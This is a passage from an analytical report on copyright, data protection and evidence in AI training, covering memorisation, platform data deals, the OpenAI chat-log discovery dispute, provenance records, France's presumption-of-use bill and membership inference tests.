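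The legal tests also differ, though less than the results suggest. British law counts storing a work in any medium as copying it, so a London judge who saw a model reproduce a memorised photograph on request could find that the model stored it. The Munich judges were more willing to infer storage from the model's output. The two courts could still disagree about a text that a model produces only rarely or after much effort.

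### How easy must extraction be?

American courts have not decided whether a model is a copy, but they have rejected the claim that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on a protected work. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model can be a copy of what it has memorised. They compare it to a jukebox that plays the chosen song only some of the time. The model need not reproduce a work every time, but it must do so often enough to rule out coincidence, because even a program that prints random characters has a tiny chance of printing any given novel.

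*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that existing methods of reconstructing training data do not necessarily show that a copy exists in the model. It also cites the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who thinks the focus should not be on how a work is physically encoded, because copyright protects expression. The objection is strongest for short or loosely similar outputs. But when researchers supplied only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and the model produced a nearly perfect copy, it is hard to see where the text came from if not from the parameters.

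Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract that work without much difficulty. Under that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of these lawsuits, but the prediction does not clearly favour the developers.

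They call this result unsatisfying as policy. Awkwardly, the answer can change after the developer has released the model. Cooper and colleagues note that later work often extracted a nearly exact passage in a single attempt, while the original method implied that about a thousand would be needed. A better extraction method would then turn a lawful model into an infringing one without any change to its parameters.

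The EU's Court of Justice may not settle this question soon, since Szpunar has advised it not to answer the training questions in *Like Company*. He does discuss the trained model as a matter of reproduction, separately from the copies developers make before and during training. But nothing indicates that Google's model had memorised Like Company's articles, whereas evidence of memorisation decided *GEMA*.

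### When is a model anonymous?

Under data protection law, the question is instead whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. A few months later, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case.

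A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They can look at how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, what limits it put on outputs, and how well the model resisted attempts to recover training data. The developer has to document this, and a regulator may conclude that the model is not anonymous if the records are inadequate.

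This test is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright, and it covers much smaller pieces of information. A name and home address take up about ten words, far fewer than the 37 that researchers require before they call something extraction, so a model could pass every test designed for novels and still reveal where someone lives. The short length also makes proof harder, because a model may guess a plausible address or find the right one on the web while answering.

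The photographer and the baker could therefore get different answers about the same model. Suppose a user types the baker's name and the generator produces a new picture with her recognisable face but a different pose, light and setting. The model would appear to hold personal data about her, and she could ask the developer to erase it. The photographer would have a much weaker claim, because copyright protects the way he photographed her, and none of that appears in the new picture.

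## Whose claim prevails when claimants disagree?

The photographer and the baker may also disagree. Suppose a developer offers to pay the photographer for permission to train on his portfolio and he accepts, but the baker does not want her face in an image generator. The directory that published the portrait blocks AI crawlers in its robots.txt file and forbids automated copying in its terms of use.

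### The portrait in Lyon and in Chicago

In Lyon, the photographer's licence settles only the copyright question. The developer has his permission, so it no longer needs the text and data mining exception for the portrait. He cannot make the directory let the crawler in, but he can send the developer his own file, which the directory can't control because the file never passes through its server.

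The directory's ban matters if the developer also wants the captions, which link faces to names. Because its block is machine-readable, the directory could use its database right to stop the developer from copying the whole collection if the copying threatened its investment.

The baker has the strongest veto. Under the GDPR she can object to the photographer passing on her picture and to the developer using it, and each must stop unless they have compelling grounds to continue. French courts also recognise a right to one's own image and read permissions narrowly, so her agreement to appear in a directory probably does not cover a sale to an AI company. However, she would earn money only if someone paid for her agreement.

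In Chicago the photographer's licence gives the developer much more protection, because the United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Illinois does require a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But the Illinois law excludes photographs, so the baker would have to show that the developer had scanned her face, perhaps to sort its pictures by person.

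Many states also let people sue over the commercial use of their likeness, but copyright can defeat the claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California ruled against two former college basketball players who had sued T3Media for selling downloads of photographs of them under licence from the college sports association. The court held that copyright law overrode their claim because they were trying to control the distribution of the photographs. They would have had a better case if the company had put their faces on merchandise. By the same reasoning, the baker has a better claim against someone who advertises with a generated picture of her than against the developer who trained on the portrait.

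The Chicago directory has no database right, and its terms bind only people who accept them. In both cities, the photographer gets the fee, and the directory gets paid only if the developer wants its copy or captions.

### Platforms that sold users' posts

The directory might instead sell access to the portrait without asking the photographer. Social media companies have done this on a large scale.

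Reddit's terms leave users the copyright in their posts but give the company a broad licence that it can pass on to others. In its 2024 filing for a stock market listing, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years, as 404 Media's *Reddit* reports. Google was reportedly paying $60 million a year to train its models on the posts. Users received none of Google's fee, which came to less than a dollar a year for each of the about 73 million people who then used Reddit daily.

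On 14 March 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to Reddit about a non-public inquiry into its sale of users' content for AI training, according to Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* (2024). The Record's *FTC investigating Reddit plan to sell user content for AI model training* notes that some of Reddit's 100,000 forums deal with highly personal matters. A man who posts about his brother's addiction has accepted Reddit's terms, but his brother has not agreed to anything and may not know that the post exists.

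A platform's licence gives it more power to sell posts than to stop others from taking them. Reddit's licence is non-exclusive, so it cannot sue a scraper for infringing its users' copyright. When it sued Anthropic in June 2025, it relied instead on claims such as breach of contract and unjust enrichment. A year earlier, Judge Alsup had dismissed a similar suit by X (formerly Twitter) against the data seller Bright Data. He reasoned that X was trying to use state law to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. If other courts agree, platforms will not be able to use their terms to claim copyright-like control over their users' posts.

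Users who object after a platform sells access to their posts can do little. In May 2024, when the programming site Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, some contributors tried to delete or deface their own answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. It was entitled to keep the answers because contributors had published them under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence.

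Companies can end a licensing deal more easily than users can. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Reddit's shares had fallen on reports that it would not extend the deal. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that they then fell 21% after Reddit announced no new licensing agreements in its quarterly results. Sales that quarter were $805 million, mostly from advertising, so Google's $60 million a year would have been about 2% of annual sales at that rate. Reddit's users had no more say in ending the deal than in starting it, and ending it will not remove the effect of their posts on models Google has already trained.

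### Publishers that did not ask their authors

Academic authors often have a weaker legal position than Reddit users because many transfer their copyright to the publisher. In May 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay it an initial $10 million for access to its academic content, with further payments from 2025 to 2027. That summer, authors complained that nobody had told them about the deal or offered them an opt-out. By August Wiley had made AI deals worth $44 million and confirmed that its authors could not opt out either. Both publishers said that authors would receive whatever royalties their contracts provided for.

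In a similar deal in November 2024, HarperCollins, by contrast, asked nonfiction authors for permission to license selected titles. An AI company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, and the author would receive half. Some authors publicly refused, an option that authors in the other deal did not have.

Academic publishers can argue that they own or control the rights and that nobody could run a large archive if they had to ask every author for permission. But many of the contracts are decades old, and an author who signed one in 1995 was not thinking about language models. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), holding that the Times and other publishers could not put freelancers' articles into electronic databases without their permission. By then the Times had for several years required freelancers to sign over the electronic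 rights, so the ruling helped authors with old contracts much more than those who came later. A rule requiring authors' separate consent for AI training would probably have the same effect unless the law also barred publishers from making that consent a condition of publication.

### What the public thinks

Few people outside the industry seem to regard publication as permission. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* reports a 2025 survey completed by 336 people, including 69 academics and 33 industry professionals working in AI. The researchers removed some responses, such as those from practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, leaving 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public.

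Among the public, 90% of respondents opposed letting companies train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent, and 4% were in favour. Most practitioners were also opposed, with 64% against and 31% in favour, even though much of their field relies on the practice.

The researchers recruited respondents through university email lists, industry contacts, social media (including Reddit) and a survey-exchange website, and most respondents lived in Europe. The percentages therefore do not represent any country's population, though the gap between the two groups is too wide to dismiss. Respondents also did not have to choose between a consent rule and cheaper or better AI products, so their answers show what they think is fair but not what they would give up for it.

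The survey also does not help choose between the photographer and the baker, because its question did not specify whose consent a company would need. The paper discusses the answers as opinions about copyright, but a respondent who read "YouTube videos" and thought of a family wedding may have been worried about the guests.

### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the publishers' need for evidence conflicts with the privacy of ChatGPT users who are not parties to the case. The publishers want to show that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and any proof would be in users' conversations. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erases chats within 30 days after users delete them.

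According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of the free version and the ordinary paid plans, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or business customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from storing their data. Organisations that had bought those terms therefore kept privacy that individuals lost, even when an individual had deleted a chat about a medical problem.

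The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Users in those places could therefore expect the chats they had deleted to be erased, unlike users in the United States.

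The two sides also disagreed over how many conversations the publishers should see. The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million and eventually agreed to 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations connected to the publishers' works. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or roughly 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. They wanted the whole sample, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

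OpenAI (2025) objected that the users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to oppose the order. It argued that removing names and contact details would still leave private matters in the text, such as a user's finances or immigration status. It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chat logs.

Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he thought three safeguards were enough: a sample that was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the publishers could use the material. Conversations that copied nothing were also relevant, because OpenAI might use them to support its fair use defence. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret wiretaps,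 which he distinguished because users give their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.

The argument that users shared their conversations voluntarily is weak, since people also tell their doctors things voluntarily without expecting a newspaper's lawyers to read them. A better reason to give the publishers access is that ordinary conversations are relevant to the case. If OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to copying news, the publishers need to be able to check. They also had reason not to want OpenAI to run the search. Data Privacy and Security Insider observes that when one party controls the search tools, the other cannot tell whether the results are complete.

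A neutral expert could have searched the sample on a secure system, reported totals, and given the lawyers only the relevant conversations. That would have addressed most of both concerns, though it would have taken more time. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

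Protecting privacy may also have damaged the evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026, and that their lawyer accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI had allegedly redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they were unusable, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). The publishers also allege that OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own checks on copying. If true, this would undermine OpenAI's claim that producing such data would be a great burden.

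Only OpenAI spoke for the users in these arguments, and it had its own reasons for keeping the logs from the publishers. Wang had refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to object. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody asked or notified the people affected. The publishers had their own lawyers and, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), asserted rights in 10.8 million works.

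### Published datasets and the people in them

A similar conflict arises before anyone sues. Creators want developers to publish their datasets so that creators can search them for their own work, but publication also shows everyone else what the datasets contain.

LAION-5B illustrates both effects. Its creators published the web addresses of its images, and the site Have I Been Trained? let anyone search them. Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION in Hamburg, found his pictures this way, as did the person who discovered their medical photographs. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 entries that they suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. They could check only because LAION had published the list, but the same list could have led abusers to the images. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in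 August 2024, but it could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

Secrecy has its own victims, such as the people who could not get their photographs out of IBM's unpublished Diversity in Faces list.

A compromise would let people search a dataset without browsing it. A developer could compute a short code, or fingerprint, from each picture and tell anyone who submits a matching fingerprint that the picture is there. The photographer has the original file, so he can compute its fingerprint and check. A stranger who knows only the baker's name could not find out whether her picture is in the dataset.

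Fingerprint search works much better for the photographer than for the baker, who may not have copies of the pictures other people have taken of her. She would need to search by face, so the developer would have to build a face recognition index of everyone in the dataset, which is a greater threat to their privacy than the original collection. Fingerprints can also leak information. If a dataset contains only patients of an HIV clinic, a match for somebody's photograph reveals their diagnosis. Fingerprint search therefore suits collections of published art and journalism, while medical data need an independent auditor who can inspect them on the patients' behalf.

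### Four ways to settle a conflict

**The strongest right wins.** Lawmakers could rank the rights in advance. The EU's Data Act does this in one respect by letting data protection law prevail if the two laws conflict. The best argument for ranking is that everyone knows the answer without going to court, which matters most to people like the baker who could never afford to. But a ranking compares types of right and ignores what is at stake for each person. If data protection always beat copyright, a minister photographed taking a bribe could have the picture removed from a news archive. If copyright always won, a photographer could sell pictures of patients against their will. The GDPR avoids both results because it does not treat data protection as an absolute right.

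**Everyone must consent.** This rule seems closest to what the survey respondents want, and it protects people whose objections are unusual. It works well for a small project with known participants, such as a hundred volunteers who record their voices, but fails for a photograph of a crowded street. If each person in a picture independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a developer can use 73% of the pictures that need three consents but only 12% of those that need twenty. One refusal also overrides everyone who wanted the picture included.

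*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies that would give or refuse consent collectively. In one imagined case, a national data protection authority must decide whether developers may train image generators on photographs people uploaded to websites years ago. The authority surveys several thousand people, then convenes a smaller group to learn how the models work and discuss the question in depth. This would make a decision possible when nobody could contact everyone affected, and the members would know far more than someone clicking "agree". But an assembly replaces unanimous consent with the judgment of a sample, so someone who objects could still lose to people who do not mind having their faces used.

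**Each right needs its own permission.** The photographer can license the work, the baker can agree to the use of her face, and the directory can sell access to its collection, but none of them can give permission for the others. IBM would have avoided much of its trouble over the Diversity in Faces dataset if it had also asked the people in the pictures. Unlike universal consent, this rule requires permission only from people with a recognised right, and a legal exception, such as the one for text and data mining, can replace that permission. Existing law in Europe and America mostly works this way.

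Separate permissions work only if the law gives each person a layer of rights. In Chicago the baker has hardly any, so she has little more than the photographer's goodwill to rely on. Separate permissions also cannot resolve the dispute over ChatGPT logs, because the publishers could exercise their right to evidence only by intruding on the users' privacy.

**A court weighs the interests.** A judge can consider the particular harm and need, and can grant part of a request. Judges Wang and Stein allowed the publishers 20 million conversations instead of billions, without the users' names. Balancing is the best rule for conflicts like this one, where both sides have a serious claim and one must give way. It is a bad rule for the baker's portrait, because a lawsuit would cost far more than the picture is worth to her, and developers would have to guess how a judge might rule on each of a billion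 images.

It also favours whoever is represented in court, and the users whose chats were at issue had no lawyer there. American courts already appoint guardians to represent children and other people who cannot speak for themselves in a lawsuit. A judge could similarly appoint a lawyer for the users, paid by OpenAI and the publishers, before deciding how much of the users' privacy to give up.

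## What a claimant must prove, and which records can prove it

A claimant with a sound legal right can still fail for lack of evidence, as Getty Images did with its training claim in London.

Suppose the photographer believes that a developer trained an image generator on his portrait of the baker. He may have to prove up to five things:

1. The portrait is his, meaning that he took it and still holds the copyright.
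2. It was in the training set.
3. Nobody entitled to give permission gave it.
4. It influenced the finished model.
5. It appears in the model's outputs, exactly or very nearly.

One piece of evidence rarely proves several of these. A dated original file supports the photographer's claim to the portrait but does not show whether it was used in training. A near-copy from the generator is good evidence that the portrait was in the training set, but he would still have to show that he took it. In *ROSS*, comparing the memos with the headnotes proved the copying, but the judges still had to decide whether the headnotes were original.

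A claimant does not need all five for every claim. A claim about copying before training can succeed without evidence of influence or outputs, but a scheme that pays people according to how much their data affected a model requires evidence of influence.

Other claimants need different proof. An agency that bought the copyright must produce the contract and proof of who took the picture. The directory needs invoices and staff records that show what it spent on checking entries. The baker only has to show that the picture and caption identify her.

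### Hashes and timestamps

The photographer can begin by proving that he had the portrait early. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, always gives 64 characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same one. A trusted timestamp then ties the code to a date:

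1. The photographer computes the hash of the original file on his own computer.
2. He sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which never sees the picture.
3. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result with its secret key and returns it as a token.
4. Years later, anyone with the file can compute the hash again, compare it with the one in the token and check the signature with the authority's public key.

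If both checks succeed, the file existed by the time in the token, because nobody could have worked out its hash without it. Under EU law, courts presume that the time is accurate if the authority has official "qualified" status. A claimant can also combine the hashes of 10,000 pictures into a single hash, timestamp it, and later prove that any one picture was included by producing about 14 other hashes.

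A timestamp does not show authorship, because anyone with a copy of a file can timestamp it. The directory's web designer could download the portrait and timestamp it. The photographer's timestamp is more persuasive if it dates from before publication, when few other people could have had the file. The camera's raw file also helps, because he never published it and few other people could have a copy.

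An exact hash is also a poor way to find the portrait in somebody else's dataset, because the hash will not match if the builder resized the picture. In that case, the photographer will need a fingerprint that tolerates small changes.

### Registration

In the United States, a creator can register a work with the Copyright Office, which records the claimed author and owner along with a copy of the work. If the owner registers within five years of publication, courts treat the facts on the certificate as true until the other side produces evidence against them. The Office examines the application but does not normally investigate who took a photograph, so a certificate helps a photographer prove authorship but is not conclusive.

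Registration also affects who can sue and for how much. Owners of American works generally have to register before they can sue. Foreign owners do not, but nobody can claim statutory damages for infringement that began before registration, unless they registered within three months of publication. The Anthropic settlement covered only books that their owners had registered in time, which is one reason it paid for only a small share of the pirated files.

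France has no such register, but French law presumes that the author is the person under whose name the work appeared (Maurel (2026), *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*). In Lyon, a credit beside the portrait on the directory's page therefore provides much of the evidence that a certificate provides in Chicago.

### Signed metadata and how it disappears

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A camera or editing program writes a manifest, a list of statements such as when the camera took the picture and what edits followed. The manifest includes a hash of the picture, and the camera or program signs the manifest. Software that checks the signature and recomputes the hash will detect unrecorded changes.

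A valid manifest proves that the holder of a particular signing key made the statements in it about a picture, but not that those statements are true. A camera can sign the time of a photograph without knowing who pressed the button, and the photographer's name may be something he typed into a menu. A manifest doesn't settle permission either. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out that a picture can have a known source and uncertain permission.

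The manifest is also easy to lose. Many websites compress uploaded pictures and discard their metadata, and a screenshot copies only the pixels. Nothing in the stripped portrait then shows that it ever had a manifest. If the portrait passes through three websites that each have an even chance of keeping the manifest, only one copy in eight will arrive with it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* proposes measuring, for every kind of signal, the probability that it survives the changes a file is likely to undergo on its actual route.

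The photographer still has his signed original, so stripping the manifest from copies does little harm to his proof of ownership. But a manifest can also state that the creator refuses AI training, and a dataset builder who downloads a stripped copy will not see that statement. C2PA allows a partial remedy, in which software uses an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find the lost manifest in an online store, but this works only if the dataset builder looks for it.

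### What developers' records show

The photographer's own files cannot show that the portrait was in the training set. That evidence is mostly in the developer's hands.

A dataset manifest lists the items in a dataset. A good one gives each file's source address, hash, licence and date of collection, so it can identify a single portrait. But the developer may not have used everything in the dataset. To show that the developer trained on the portrait, the photographer would also need the configuration files that name the data the training software read.

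Many developers could not produce a good manifest even if they wanted to, because records get lost when they merge datasets. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) identifies many partial tools for tracing data but no complete system.

Crawl logs record each address a crawler requested, with the time and the server's response. The directory's web server also logs its visitors, so the directory may be able to show without the developer's help that a crawler fetched the portrait. However, crawlers can give a false name, and websites often delete old logs. The directory's log also won't show a visit from the developer if the developer got the page from Common Crawl, but anyone can search Common Crawl's index by web address.

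American courts can order a developer to let the other side inspect its training data. In the New York litigation, OpenAI provided machines on which the publishers' experts could search. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the search data on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the folder structure and file names that would have shown how it had used each article. It blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. Experts can find a single sentence this way, but a photographer would not pay for 150 hours of their time over one portrait. In France, a judge can authorise a surprise seizure of evidence before a lawsuit, but not at a data centre abroad, such as one in Virginia.

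The public disclosures are much less detailed. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the summary should identify the crawlers, the collection period and the large public datasets. It should also list the top 10% of the domains scraped, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

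According to Maurel's report, the ranking depends on how much content the developer took from each domain. A developer that scraped 20 million domains would name only two million, probably leaving out the photographer's own website. Even if the directory's domain is on the list, the summary does not show which of its pages the developer took. The Commission recommends that developers answer right holders' questions about particular domains, but they can refuse.

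California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. A developer can meet the last requirement by stating that its data include both, which would not help the photographer or the baker.

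| Record | Smallest thing it identifies | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | One file | The developer, unless it publishes the list |
| Crawl log | One request for one address | The developer (the website has its own log) |
| Court-ordered inspection | One file or sentence | The other side's lawyers and experts |
| EU training summary | One domain, if among the largest | Everyone |
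| California summary | One dataset | Everyone |

### Permission, influence and outputs

The photographer cannot easily prove that nobody gave permission, so American courts usually expect a developer that relies on a licence to produce it. He should still check his own contracts first, since an agency or website may have had the right to license the portrait.

In Europe the dispute is more often about the opt-out. Robert Kneschke lost in Hamburg partly because he had not shown that software could have recognised his agency's prohibition in 2021. A right holder therefore needs dated copies of the robots.txt file and the website's terms, which he can timestamp as he would a photograph. The Internet Archive has old copies of many such files. The European Commission has been finishing a study of a registry that would identify works by digital fingerprint. An opt-out recorded there would apply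 to a picture wherever it appeared, even without its metadata.

To measure the portrait's influence directly, a developer would train the model with and without it and compare the results. This is far too expensive for a large model. It would also be inconclusive, because training runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random values, and one portrait among billions of images would probably make a smaller difference than that. Researchers can estimate influence without retraining, but a court should be cautious about using these estimates to divide money.

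Outputs are the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect and the easiest to spoil. The photographer should record the prompt, the date, the model version and the number of attempts, including the failures. He should also turn off web search, because otherwise the system may find the portrait online while answering. Even a perfect copy does not show where the developer got the picture. If the picture came from a website that had not opted out, his proof that the directory had opted out might not help him.

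### Laws that would presume use

Right holders can seldom see the detailed records, so some lawmakers want courts to presume use. On 8 April 2026 the French Senate unanimously adopted a bill to this effect by the senator Laure Darcos and colleagues. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if a clue about the system's development, deployment or outputs made this plausible. The provider could then try to prove the contrary. The rule would also apply to cases already in progress.

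The Conseil d'État, which advises the French parliament on bills and is France's highest administrative court, found no constitutional obstacle to the bill. *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (Conseil d'État, 2026) says that a single clue could be enough, such as an output, a scientific article, a developer's public admission, or a fact whose disclosure a foreign court compelled. A French photographer could therefore benefit from documents that American authors had paid to obtain.

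Maurel, who reported on the bill for the National Assembly's cultural affairs committee, would also treat a developer's use of pirate libraries and a model's memorisation of protected content as clues. He suggests that outputs in an artist's style could be enough too, and mentions the pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli that spread online in 2025. Style is the weakest of these clues because it suggests that the model was trained on many pictures that look like Ghibli's, some of which may be by fans, but not that it was trained on any particular Ghibli frame.

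Under the bill, the court would presume use but not infringement. The judge would still decide whether the text and data mining exception applied, so the photographer would still need evidence of his opt-out. The baker would not benefit, because the presumption covers only copyright and neighbouring rights. The directory probably would not benefit either, since French law treats the database right separately.

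Developers' main objection is that they cannot prove a negative. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues that no provider could show that it had not used a particular work among billions of parameters. But the provider would search its training data, not its parameters, which is feasible if its records are complete. Maurel answers that companies are responsible for tracing what they use and that the bill would encourage them to keep better records. The objection is stronger for a small company that builds a product on someone else's model, though the Conseil d'État points out that such a company could bring the model's provider into the case.

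Rudoni's complaint about the low threshold is harder to answer. Works of the same genre and period resemble one another, so almost any claimant could point to a similarity, and he fears that some would sue just to get settlements. Maurel replies that lawsuits are expensive for creators, and that providers who expect to carry the burden of proof will buy licences instead. But companies might buy licences to avoid weak claims as well as strong ones. Requiring evidence that points to the particular work, such as a memorised passage or an entry in a published dataset, would remove much of the risk from weak claims.

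*Amendement N°AC9* (2026), proposed by the deputy Éric Bothorel, would have exempted providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but the Assembly's committee rejected it. The rejection makes sense, because a provider can fulfil those duties without naming any works.

In November 2026 the French developer Mistral and the digital industry association Afnum were still fighting the bill (Satellifacts, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). Industry groups warned that some models might leave France but named none (Boero, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, 2026). President Emmanuel Macron reportedly called the bill "idiotic". According to Electron Libre's *Presumption of use opponents still struggle to propose an alternative*, the developers have not explained in any of their arguments how else a right holder could prove use.

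The bill is not law. The Assembly did not reach it on 11 June. On 18 November the committee adopted a compromise amendment, so deputies may end up voting on a different text from the Senate's (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day, deputies ran out of time to examine the bill (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

The European Parliament wants courts to presume that a provider used a claimant's work if the provider has not been fully transparent. Its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), calls for a list of every protected item used in training and for detailed records of crawling. A provider that lost in court would pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs. This addresses the complaint about impossible proof better than the French bill does, because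 a provider could avoid the presumption by publishing the list. But presumed use would also trigger the legal consequences of infringement, which seems to leave less room for the mining exception.

Members voted for the resolution by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). It is not binding, and only the Commission can propose such a law. In its reply, the Commission promised to look into strengthening right holders' position in enforcement but did not commit to a presumption.

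### Proofs of training data

A list of works helps only if it is complete. A developer that wanted to hide the portrait could publish a manifest without it, and the photographer could not tell. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a "proof of training data", in which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. A typical version works as follows:

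1. Before training, the developer hashes the dataset, the order in which the model will see it and the training settings, and timestamps the result. This stops it from rewriting the list later.
2. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters at that moment.
3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier the data, the settings and the checkpoints, under a duty of confidentiality.
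4. The verifier picks some segments of the training, repeats them from one checkpoint, and checks that the result closely matches the next. An exact match is unlikely because computer chips round numbers slightly differently.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud also propose a check that needs less computation. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data the developer says came immediately before it.

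Storing one checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand checkpoints take 140 terabytes. Repeating 50 of the thousand segments takes about 5% of the original computation, which could cost millions of dollars for a large model.

Even then, the proof is much better at exposing large falsifications than small ones. A random check of 50 of the thousand segments would almost certainly find a false one if the developer had falsified 100, but if it had hidden the portrait in a single segment, the check would have only a 5% chance of including that segment. Researchers have also found ways to forge the records in an earlier scheme, proof of learning. A developer that started from another company's model would need a proof for that model too.

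The verifier sees the whole dataset, which developers want to keep secret and which may contain other people's personal data. A court could appoint an expert who is bound to confidentiality. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the verifier without revealing the data, but it takes much more computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step took 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters, and checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and Llama 3.1 70B is 7,000 times larger than that model.

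All these methods need a developer that planned for them before training and cooperates, either voluntarily or under a court order. Without that cooperation, the photographer has only the finished model to examine.

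## Testing a finished model for signs of a dataset

A finished model usually fits its training examples slightly better than similar examples it wasn't trained on. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a particular example, such as the baker's portrait, was in the training data. Researchers call examples in the training data "members" and all others "non-members".

The loss measures how well a model fits an example. A language model has a low loss on a text if it gives high probabilities to the words that come next. An image generator has a low loss on a picture if it reconstructs the picture well from a noisy copy. The simplest test sets a threshold and treats every example with a loss below it as part of the training data.

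Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this test on a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes. They had trained it on half of a set of 50,000 pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% had been used in training. None of the 1% with the highest loss had been. A developer could use such a test to argue that a picture was not in the training data, but it would give a claimant very little evidence that one was.

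The test fails because some examples are easier than others for any model. A generator may have a low loss on a plain studio portrait it was never trained on and a high loss on a crowded night scene it was trained on.

### Comparing with reference models

Carlini and colleagues therefore ask how unusual a loss is for one particular example. Applied to the portrait, their test works as follows:

1. The tester trains many reference models, built like the suspect model, on random samples of similar data. Half of the samples include the portrait and half do not.
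2. The tester measures the loss on the portrait in every reference model, rescales the results and fits one bell curve to each half.
3. The tester measures the suspect model's loss on the portrait and compares the heights of the two curves at that point.

The result is a likelihood ratio:

Λ = p(loss | trained with the portrait) / p(loss | trained without it)

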